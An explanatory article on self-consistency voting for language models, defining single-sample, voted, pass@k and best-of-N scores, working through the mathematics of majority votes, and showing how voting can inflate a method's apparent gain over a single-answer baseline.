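# Self-consistency voting and fair comparison with single-sample baselines

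## What is a voted score, and how does it differ from a single-sample score?

Self-consistency means asking a language model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. It needs no new training or second model, and it raises accuracy on many tests, sometimes by a lot. It also makes other techniques harder to evaluate, because a technique that includes a vote can beat a plain model that answered once, even if nothing else about the technique helps. To spot this, a reader first has to know which of several similar-looking scores a paper reports.

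### Benchmarks, greedy decoding and temperature

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the fraction of them that a model gets right. GSM8K, a common benchmark in this literature, is a set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), with about 1,000 reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Scoring is usually based only on the final number, so a correct answer gets full credit even if the working is wrong.

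Language models of that period did poorly on such problems when they had to give the answer immediately. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with the intermediate steps written out before the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution includes the step that 2 cans hold 6 balls before the total of 11. The model then imitates this format on the new question. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K.

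A model writes its chain of thought one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some rule has to choose among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which gives one nearly fixed answer per question. Wei and colleagues used it for their results. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called the temperature has sharpened or flattened them. With $u_i$ for the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the rule as

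$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose raw scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring token gets 73% of the probability at $T=1$, 81% at $T=0.7$, and more than 99.99% at $T=0.1$, which is practically greedy decoding. At any temperature well above zero, the model will sometimes pick the less likely token, and one different token early on can change the rest of the chain. So the same model can give different final answers to the same question across tries.

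### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed to exploit that variation. Their procedure replaces greedy decoding and leaves the model and the prompt alone:

1. Give the model the usual chain-of-thought prompt and the question.
2. Sample $m$ complete outputs independently, at a temperature above zero.
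3. Read off the final answer $a_i$ from each output (for arithmetic, the first number after the words "The answer is"), ignore the reasoning that led to it, and return the most frequent answer.

In symbols, the returned answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not, so the sum just counts the votes for $a$. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, which is why the method works on questions nobody has solved yet. People usually call it a majority vote, but a plurality is enough: an answer with 12 votes out of 40 wins if no other answer has as many.

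In one of their examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered 40 under greedy decoding because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled reasoning chains reached 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

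The hope is that this pattern is typical. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, explain the benefit by saying that a question has many wrong answers and very few right ones, so errors scatter while correct chains meet. That is an assumption about how a model's errors fall, and it can be false. If the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more samples only make the wrong answer's victory more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a 64-sample vote with a single sample for small models on hard science questions and found that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on most of the problems. (This need not lower the overall score, since the gains on the remaining problems can be bigger than the losses.)

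### Four scores from one set of samples

Someone who has sampled $k$ answers per question can compute at least four different accuracies from them. The table shows invented data for two questions with five answers each. The "judge" is any program that takes the five outputs and picks one.

| | Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Share correct | Vote returns | Any correct? | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
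| Question 1 | 25 | 25, 40, 25, 35, 45 | 2 of 5 | 25 (right) | yes | 40 (wrong) |
| Question 2 | 18 | 12, 12, 18, 12, 9 | 1 of 5 | 12 (wrong) | yes | 18 (right) |
| Score | | | avg@5 = 30% | maj@5 = 50% | pass@5 = 100% | best-of-5 = 50% |

**avg@k** is the mean accuracy of the $k$ separate answers. It estimates the single-sample score, which is the accuracy to expect when the model answers each question once. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes it as single-attempt success, or what a user gets from running the system once. Many papers call this quantity pass@1 even when they drew dozens of samples to estimate it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, defines pass@1 as this mean, with 64 samples per question for AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. DeepSeek had tried greedy decoding but dropped it because, on long reasoning outputs, it produced more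 repetition and scores that varied a great deal between saved versions of the model.

**maj@k**, the voted score, is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among the $k$ samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues write it maj1@k, and DeepSeek writes cons@64 for a vote ("consensus") over 64 samples and reports it separately from pass@1. Voting also needs rules for ties and for outputs with no readable answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) gives ties to the lowest-numbered answer option, and found that random tie-breaking made almost no difference to its analysis. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) counts all unreadable outputs as votes for a single answer, and scores the question as wrong if that answer wins.

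**pass@k** is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. They recommend drawing $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

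for each question. The ratio is the probability that $k$ samples drawn from the pool without replacement are all wrong. In the table, pass@3 comes to 0.9 for the first question and 0.6 for the second. Unlike the vote, pass@k needs someone who already knows the right answer (or has the tests), because otherwise nobody can tell which of the $k$ samples was the good one.

**Best-of-N** is the accuracy of the single sample that a judge picks out of $N$. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and returned the highest-scoring of 100 samples. The result depends on the judge. A perfect judge would reach pass@k (*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, 2025), and a bad one can do worse than a random pick. With Cobbe and colleagues' smaller generator, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then started to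 fall. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. In the table, the judge and the vote both score 50%, but they get different questions right.

On real data these numbers can differ widely. Codex-S, a code-writing model, solved 37.7% of Chen and colleagues' problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the answer was chosen by the model's average token probability, and 77.5% when it was chosen by running the tests. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva, a 62-billion-parameter model, on MATH, a harder set of competition-style mathematics problems. It scored 27.6% with one greedy answer, 43.4% with a vote over 256 samples, and 84.5% on pass@256. The last figure overstates its ability somewhat, since with 256 tries some right answers come from wrong reasoning. After a manual check, the researchers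 put the true figure above 68%. A careless reader could quote any of the first three Minerva figures as "Minerva's score on MATH".

### Averaging and voting do different things

The pair that people most easily confuse is avg@k and maj@k, because both come with a label like "64 samples".

Averaging over more samples makes the estimate steadier but does not push the score up. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for four of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models by comparing averages over fewer samples with a 64-sample reference. The gap shrank as the number of samples grew, and at 32 samples it was generally about 1 point. Two 64-sample averages for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 both came to 71.8%, but two for a 7-billion-parameter model in the same series differed by 1.4 points. A lab that publishes one lucky pass through a test can therefore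 overstate its model's performance, and averaging reduces that risk.

A voted score measures a system made of a model, a sampler and a counter, which generates $k$ outputs for every answer it returns. The five answers in the table can also be used to compute the voted score for smaller $k$. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) does this by averaging over every subset of size $k$ and splitting the credit when answers tie. For $k=1$ the result equals the single-sample score, which is 0.4 for the first question and 0.2 for the second. For $k=3$ the values are 0.5 and 0.1, and for $k=5$ they are 1 and 0. The average single-sample score is the same for every $k$, while the voted score for each question moves towards 1 or 0 as $k$ grows. The effect on the total score depends on how many questions move in each direction.

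The difference between maj@k and avg@k on the same samples, 20 points in the table, therefore directly measures how much voting added, and *Sequent-Prover* uses it this way. The difference between pass@k and maj@k, 50 points in the table, is how much a better way of choosing among the same samples could still gain.

Many papers use greedy decoding as the baseline, which gives yet another slightly different score. Wang and colleagues report that UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 23.6% on a set of algebra questions with greedy decoding and 19.7% (±2.5 points) with one sampled answer. Some of that gap could be luck, but a gain over greedy decoding may still differ from a gain over avg@k.

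### The 2022 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four families of language models. They sampled 40 outputs per question, took the vote, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The baseline was one greedy answer to the same chain-of-thought prompt. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM-540B's score from 56.5% to 74.4% with no change to the model. Other gains were smaller. The same model went from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, scored 8.2% with or without voting on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words.

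This comparison of 40 samples against one was appropriate because the vote was the method under test, so the baseline had to be the same model without the vote. When the researchers compared self-consistency with rival ways of using many outputs, they gave each method the same number of outputs. One rival shuffled the worked examples in the prompt into 40 different orders, took a greedy answer for each, and voted over those answers. With LaMDA on GSM8K, a single greedy answer scored 17.1%, this rival 19.2%, and self-consistency 27.7%. Self-consistency's 8.5-point lead over the rival can't have come from having more votes. The researchers also named the added computation as a limitation, and suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples to reduce the computation while keeping most of the gain.

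Voting has remained in wide use since, but the size of its benefit has varied. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured the accuracy gain from using eight samples instead of one, which appeared about three times as large without reasoning as with it.

Comparing a voted score with a single-sample score is misleading when the idea under test is something other than the vote. Lewkowycz and colleagues built Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and the new training data was the main novelty of their work. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one greedy answer and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The Minerva of the same size scored 58.8% with one greedy answer and 78.5% with a 40-sample vote. The new data therefore added 2.3 points without voting and 4.1 points with it. A reader who saw only PaLM's greedy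 score and Minerva's voted score would have credited the data with the whole 22-point difference, most of which came from the vote.

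## How much accuracy can voting add when the reasoning stays the same?

How much a vote adds depends on how a model's answers to each question spread out, and a short calculation shows what to expect.

### Two possible answers

Take a question with only two possible answers, and suppose the model gives the right one with probability $p$ on every try, independently of its other tries. With an odd number of votes $k$ there are no ties, so the vote is right whenever more than half of the samples are right. One particular set of $j$ right and $k-j$ wrong samples has probability $p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$, and there are $\binom{k}{j}$ such sets. Adding up all the winning counts gives

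$$P_k(p) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

With two possible answers and independent votes that are each right with probability $p=0.6$, a majority of three is right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 0.648$. This rises to 0.683 with five votes, 0.753 with 11, and about 0.90 with 41. At $p=0.4$, the wrong answer has probability 0.6 on each vote, so these figures become the probabilities that the majority is wrong, and 41 votes give the right answer only about 10% of the time.

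On yes-or-no questions, voting over two samples is no more accurate than taking one. If each sample is independently right with probability $p$, both are right with probability $p^2$. They disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a coin toss then picks the right answer half the time, so the total accuracy is $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves more generally that, with fair tie-breaking, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. So if a two-sample method beats a single sample on yes-or-no questions, the improvement doesn't come from counting votes.

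Taking a majority vote over three samples instead of using one raises accuracy by $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample is right. This gain peaks at 9.6 percentage points when $p$ is about 0.79. The largest gains need many votes and a $p$ just above one half, where the chance of a right answer can rise from barely 50% to nearly 100%.

### The same average score can hide very different gains

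A benchmark mixes questions with different values of $p$. Suppose $p=0.6$ for 70% of the questions and $p=0.4$ for the other 30%. The single-sample score is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$. Five votes raise it to $0.7 \times 0.683 + 0.3 \times 0.317 = 0.573$, and 41 votes raise it to about 0.66. With more votes, the score approaches 0.70, because the majority answer becomes almost always right in the first group and almost always wrong in the second. Voting can therefore add up to 16 points in this example without changing the model's answer probabilities.

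The 0.54 alone would not have predicted this. All four of these invented two-answer benchmarks have the same single-sample score:

| Benchmark | 1 sample | 5 votes | 41 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has $p=0.54$ | 0.54 | 0.575 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 70% have $p=0.6$, 30% have $p=0.4$ | 0.54 | 0.573 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 54% always right, 46% always wrong | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
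| 40% have $p=0.9$, 60% have $p=0.3$ | 0.54 | 0.494 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy at five votes but end up 30 points apart as the number of votes grows without bound, so accuracy with a few votes is a poor guide to accuracy with many.

Sampling each question twice is enough to distinguish many of these cases. Liu shows that on two-answer questions, a three-sample vote is certain to be more accurate than a single sample if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. In the 70/30 benchmark, the two frequencies are 48% and 22%, which just meets this condition. In the last row they are 32% and 30%, which does not, and voting lowers accuracy there. Liu also tried the method on two real yes-or-no tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether two questions mean the same thing. In one comparison,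 the model with the lower single-sample accuracy overtook the other after voting. A ranking based on single samples may therefore not hold when voting is used for both models.

### Many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the winner is the answer the model is most likely to give. The voted score therefore approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct (leaving exact ties aside). Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call such questions "aligned". *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly calls the vote a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common answer.

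A right answer with probability 0.3 can thus win nearly every time if the wrong answers are scattered, or lose nearly every time if one of them has probability 0.4. How often the model is right does not settle the matter. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, have a striking example. A pool holds 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them correct, and nine drawn at random get to vote. If all 12 wrong answers are the same, the correct answer needs five of the nine votes, and it wins 20.5% of the time. If the 12 wrong answers all differ, two correct votes are enough, and it wins 97.8% of the time. The single-sample accuracy is 40% in both cases. (Someone with a log of only "right" and "wrong" marks can therefore only put bounds on the voted score.)

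Real answers fall between these extremes. Gui and colleagues compared the voted score with the score from a stricter rule that counts a question as solved only if more than half of the nine votes are correct. Over 104 combinations of model and test, the voted score was higher by a median of 5.78 points. The binomial formula, which assumes two possible answers, would understate the voted score by roughly that much.

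A change to a model's sampling can raise its single-sample score and lower its voted score. For example, if the probability of the right answer rises from 35% to 38% while that of the leading wrong answer rises from 30% to 45%, one sample is more likely to be right, but a large vote will now be wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports this pattern for power sampling, a technique that favours outputs that already have a high probability under the model. The total probability of correct answers rose, but their lead over the wrong ones shrank.

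Both calculations assume that samples of the same question are independent, and that each question has its own probabilities. The second assumption matters. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* uses stored data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A simulation that gave every question the same average accuracy predicted that a 50-sample vote would be wrong at most 0.6% of the time in three of four data sets, and 8.8% in the fourth. The real votes were wrong 42–60% of the time.

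Independence holds up better, though not everywhere. For five open-weight models (models anyone can download), drawing answers independently from the model's answer distribution for each question reproduced nearly all of the agreement among wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59–78% on AIME, the high-school competition. The GPT-4.1 samples were collected using a different procedure, which may partly explain the shortfall.

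### How quickly the gain arrives

The lead of the most probable answer sets the speed. Write $p_1$ for its probability, $p_2$ for that of the runner-up, and $x$ for the number of samples. Feng and colleagues show that the chance of the vote missing the most probable answer is at most about

$$\exp(-m x), \qquad m = (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2$$

If the top two answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, this bound drops below 5% after 88 samples. If they have probabilities 0.4 and 0.35, it takes about 1,800. The bound is loose for small votes. For a two-answer question with $p=0.6$ and 41 samples, it allows an error rate of up to 44%, while the true rate is about 10%. But the convergence rate it predicts matches Feng and colleagues' measurements on small open models, where questions with a larger $m$ converged faster.

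On any one question, then, the error falls exponentially. Over a whole benchmark it falls much more slowly, because near-ties hold up the average. When $p_1$ and $p_2$ are close, $m$ is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the density of questions near $m=0$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and averaging the error over them gives

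$$\int_0^\infty e^{-mx}\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\, dm = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{x}}$$

This is a power law in which halving the remaining distance to the limit takes four times as many samples. It explains why the first few votes add so much of the accuracy and why curves like these still rise slowly after dozens of samples. Feng and colleagues found power-law curves on free-response questions, for example with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. On multiple-choice questions, the error often fell and then rose again. They suspect that when there are only a few wrong options, wrong answers concentrate on one of them more often.

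### When more votes lower the score

Self-consistency's accuracy does not always improve with more samples. The last row of the table above is a counterexample, and there are others on real benchmarks. This contradicts the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which lists monotonic improvement with the number of samples as a property of the method.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, took votes over up to 1,000 GPT-3.5 samples on multiple-choice tasks and saw accuracy rise at first and then fall. In a set of 500 claims to fact-check, each sample had a 67% chance of answering one question correctly, and adding samples made the vote more likely to be correct. On another question, where each sample had a 34% chance of being correct and a 56% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, adding samples left the correct answer with almost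 no chance of winning the vote.

A mixture of the two kinds can produce the rise and fall if the easy questions settle first. Suppose half of the questions have $p=0.85$ and half have $p=0.4$, with two possible answers each. The score is 0.625 with one sample and 0.646 with three. By then nearly all the easy questions are answered correctly, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling with more votes. The score drops to 0.622 with 11 votes and about 0.55 with 41, and its limit is 0.50. Chen and colleagues' theorem states the condition for this the wrong way round, but their simulations show the right pattern. If the hard questions settle first, the curve falls and then rises.

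In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna measured on how many questions voting lowers accuracy. Two small models without reasoning training each answered the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. A vote over all 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 49.5–63.6%) and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B (59.1–71.7%). Voting still raised the total score, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

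The losses are smaller than the gains because a right answer that loses a large vote must have had a probability below 50%, so voting can remove less than 50 points of accuracy on that question. A right answer that wins among four options can start as low as 25%, so voting can add up to 75 points. The largest observed losses (47 and 46 points) and gains (66 and 70 points) are within these limits.

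The overall gains are also less reliable than they look. Bahuguna had set aside 151 questions to confirm hypotheses formed on the other 47. On those 151, voting did not improve Qwen's accuracy (0.3182 with one sample, 0.3179 with 64), so its whole gain came from the other 47, which were easier. Llama's accuracy on the 151 rose from 0.252 to 0.305, but its single-sample score there is what random guessing would give.

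Strong agreement among samples did not guarantee a correct answer either. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples agreed least.

Voting can also harm even smaller models on easier maths. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, each at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits, on 200 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH). They compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples and counted the questions the vote fixed (wrong to right) and broke (right to wrong). It fixed 4–12.5% and broke 3–10.5%, for a net gain of 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen on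 MATH-500, it fixed 4% and broke 7%, so the score fell from 12.5% to 9.5%.

That 3-point loss is six questions from a single run, so it may be due to chance. The harm also seems to have a different cause than on GPQA Diamond. In 80–90% of the cases where voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one, the winner had at most two of the five votes. Two votes are weak evidence of which answer the model gives most often. With 40 samples, voting might get some of these questions right.

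### How large is the gain for recent models?

PaLM's 17.9-point gain on GSM8K dates from 2022. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) argues that the technique has become wasteful because strong models now get most questions right the first time. Going from one sample to 20 added 0.4 points to the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around 10 samples and dipped slightly after 15.

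These figures are weak evidence for a general decline. Loo ran Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so the 0.4-point drop is one question. The drop may also reflect the judgement of a second model, which read the samples and chose the most consistent answer in place of a vote count. More importantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 2 points left to gain on MATH-500 and gained 1.6 of them, which cut its errors by 80%.

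A better test comes from Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The threefold difference mentioned earlier comes from MATH-500, where voting over eight samples instead of taking one added an average of 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four others. Althoubi calls this comparison invalid because the reasoning models started much closer to 100%. Dividing each gain by the points still available gives 0.250 for the reasoning models and 0.249 for the others. On four other benchmarks, where both groups had more room to improve, the reasoning models gained a larger share of the available points (0.163 against 0.091) and more raw points.

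Althoubi also tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. By the logic of the pool of 20, this should make voting less useful. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects on voting roughly cancelled.

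Dividing the other results in the same way puts them on one scale. The comparison is rough because the numbers of samples differ and PaLM's single answer came from greedy decoding.

| Models and test | Samples | Score with one answer | Gain from voting | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K | 40 | 56.5% | 17.9 points | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2% | 2.7 points | 4% |
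| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 27.3% | 4.0 points | 6% |
| Four non-reasoning models, MATH-500 | 8 | 84.4–90.2% | 3.5 points | 25% |
| Four reasoning models, MATH-500 | 8 | 94.8–96.4% | 1.1 points | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 (a model picks the answer) | 15 | 98.0% | 1.6 points | 80% |

Voting now adds less raw accuracy on tests that models nearly solve, because few errors are left to remove. The share of errors it removes has not declined in the same way, and that share is smallest for two weak models on a hard test. A researcher therefore has to run the vote to learn how much it will improve a baseline on a given benchmark, because the gain can't be predicted from the model's strength alone.

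Adding votes to an already large vote can improve accuracy very little. Gui and colleagues compared 9 votes with 17 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with up to ten options. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three reasoning settings of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The nine-vote scores ranged from 39% to 66%, which left plenty of room to improve, but the eight extra votes added only 0.19 to 0.56 points. On 14 older sets of stored answers, the same increase in votes changed the score by between −0.22 and 3.33 points.

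## How does a vote make a method look better than its baseline?

When a method votes and its baseline answers once, the reported gain is a sum of two gains. Write $M$ for the method's score, $S$ for the plain model's single-sample score, and $V$ for the voted baseline, which is the plain model voting with the same budget as the method (counted in samples for now). Then

$$M - S = (M - V) + (V - S)$$

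Only $M-V$ can be credited to the method. The remainder, $V-S$, is what the plain model gains from voting, and anyone can measure it without running the method.

In the invented benchmark from the previous section, 70% of the questions have $p=0.6$ and 30% have $p=0.4$. The plain model scores 0.54 with one sample and 0.573 with five votes. If someone adds a useless step, such as a sentence in the prompt that has no effect on the answers, and votes over five samples, the method also scores 0.573. The step appears to add 3.3 points, but the whole gain comes from voting. If the step does slight harm and the five-sample method scores 0.56, it still looks 2 points better than the single-sample baseline, although it is 1.3 points worse than plain voting ($2.0 = -1.3 + 3.3$).

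The same thing can happen with real scores. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports four GSM8K results for PaLM-540B. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning but contains no worked examples scored 43.0% with one answer and 70.1% with a 40-sample vote. A prompt with worked examples scored 56.9% and 74.4%. The prompt with worked examples scores higher in both fair comparisons, by 13.9 and 4.3 points. But if only the prompt without examples uses voting, it scores 13.2 points higher, because the comparison leaves out the 17.5 points that voting adds to the other prompt ($13.2 = -4.3 + 17.5$). The paper reports all four scores, so readers can avoid this mistake.

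Voting can also hide a drop in a model's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues gave a model flawed prompts, its greedy accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting raised it above 17.1%.

### What the identity leaves open

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, uses the same identity for systems in which several models cooperate, and calls it accounting, "not causal identification". The identity holds for any three numbers. $M-V$ includes the effects of every difference between the method and the voted baseline, including prompt wording, temperature, tools, longer outputs and luck. A positive value means that the method as a whole beat plain voting on that test, but it does not show which part was responsible.

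How much a method adds may also depend on whether the evaluation uses voting. Minerva's extra training data, for example, added more points with voting than without it. Both gains are real, and which one matters depends on how people will use the model.

Voting often accounts for a meaningful part of a method's gain over its baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 72 baselines for which five published studies gave both a greedy score and a score for several combined samples. The combined samples did better in 64 of them, and the average difference was 3.6 points with each study weighted equally. Of 123 multi-agent results that beat the greedy baseline, 53 did not beat the combined-sample baseline.

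### Where the extra votes come from

When a vote is easy to miss, it is usually one of several components in a method named after something else, and few researchers hide it on purpose.

A pipeline can look better than its baseline because it ends with a vote. Several examples come from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into an SQL database query. The system in *SQL-to-Schema Enhances Schema Linking in Text-to-SQL* (2024) writes an initial query, uses it to work out which tables and columns matter, and then uses that information to write another. Finally, it votes among all the queries it has written for the question. The paper describes the vote openly, but comparing the whole pipeline with a model that writes one query would still credit the table-finding idea with any gain from the vote. Debate has the same structure when several copies of a model read each other's answers, revise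 their own, and then vote.

A method can vote at temperature zero by using several prompts or input formats. *Leveraging Prior Experience* (2024) describes a system that builds three different prompts, gets one query from each, runs the queries and checks whether their results agree. This is still a small vote, even though the system was designed to avoid the cost and extra errors of high-temperature sampling.

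Dönder, Hommel and colleagues (2025), in *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger*, describe the database to the model in several text formats and choose among the resulting queries, mainly by voting. On BIRD, a benchmark of realistic database questions, Qwen3-8B scored 44.98% with one call and 57.04% with their method, N-rep, which typically makes eight. That 12-point gain mixes the formats with the vote. A fairer test in the same paper uses another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gives ordinary self-consistency as many candidate queries as N-rep. N-rep's lead was then about 2 points. (Its candidates were also cheaper, since they contained no written reasoning. On the other hand, the researchers had picked its formats by their accuracy on a tenth of the development questions, which may explain some of the lead.)

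If the same held for Qwen3-8B, roughly 10 of the 12 points it gained would come from having several queries to choose from. This is a guess, because the paper has no voted baseline for that model. The missing baseline also affects the paper's conclusion about model size. Dönder and colleagues infer that N-rep reduces reliance on model size because it gained 12 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7 with the 32-billion one, but plain voting could produce the same pattern.

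A method that samples and votes differs from a greedy baseline in both the number of answers and how the model produces each one. The change in decoding alone can affect the result, as it did for UL2 on algebra questions. To separate the two effects, a researcher can sample the baseline at the method's temperature and report its average score and its voted score from the same outputs.

Some outputs contain no answer that the scoring program can read, and some SQL queries fail to run. A baseline that answers once gets zero for these, but a voting method may drop them. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a system that samples 16 queries, discards those that fail or return an empty result, and picks from the largest group of queries with matching results. *C3* (2023) also removes errors before voting.

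Discarding unreadable outputs can raise a score a lot, even without voting. Suppose that on every question a model is right 50% of the time, wrong 20% of the time and unreadable 30% of the time. Its single-sample score is 0.50. A program that makes up to three attempts and returns the first readable answer scores $0.5 \times (1 + 0.3 + 0.09) = 0.695$. Retrying adds 19.5 percentage points, and the baseline could have used it too.

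### Training on the model's own votes

A vote can also happen during training, and then the final score shows no sign of it. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) has an early version, in which a model samples several reasoning chains per question, votes, and then trains on the chains that reached the winning answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied the idea to the test questions themselves. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely:

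1. Sample 64 answers to a test question.
2. Treat the most frequent answer as if it were correct.
3. Reward sampled answers that match it with 1 and all others with 0, and adjust the model accordingly.
4. Go through the whole test set in this way many times.

The trained model answers without voting, but the training procedure takes a vote on each test question before first learning from it. If the researchers had submitted the winning answers without training the model, they would have had the untrained model's voted score. The trained model's score should therefore be compared with that voted score rather than with the untrained model's single-sample score.

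On AIME 2024, training raised the single-sample score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%, which Zuo and colleagues present as a 211% improvement. At the start of training, the majority answers were already right 37% of the time. Voting alone would therefore have given about 24 of the 27 points. The other 3 points amount to one question, since AIME 2024 has 30 questions.

On MATH-500, by contrast, training raised the same model's score from 46.7% to 83.4%, 17 points above the 66.4% that the untrained model scored with a 64-sample vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports these results and takes the vote score from the TTRL paper.

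A model can become more accurate than the votes it learns from, partly because a wrong label still gives mostly correct rewards. If the correct answer is 25 and the vote picks 40, samples that say 12 or 17 still get a reward of 0, as they should. On AIME, 37% of the labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered.

Training on one question also changes the answers to others, because all questions share one set of model parameters. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one set of problems and tested it on another. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would have changed.

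Some of the gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers. Zuo and colleagues limited most models to 3,072 tokens per answer. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 2,339 tokens before training, which suggests that it often reached the limit before giving an answer. After training, it averaged 624 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%.

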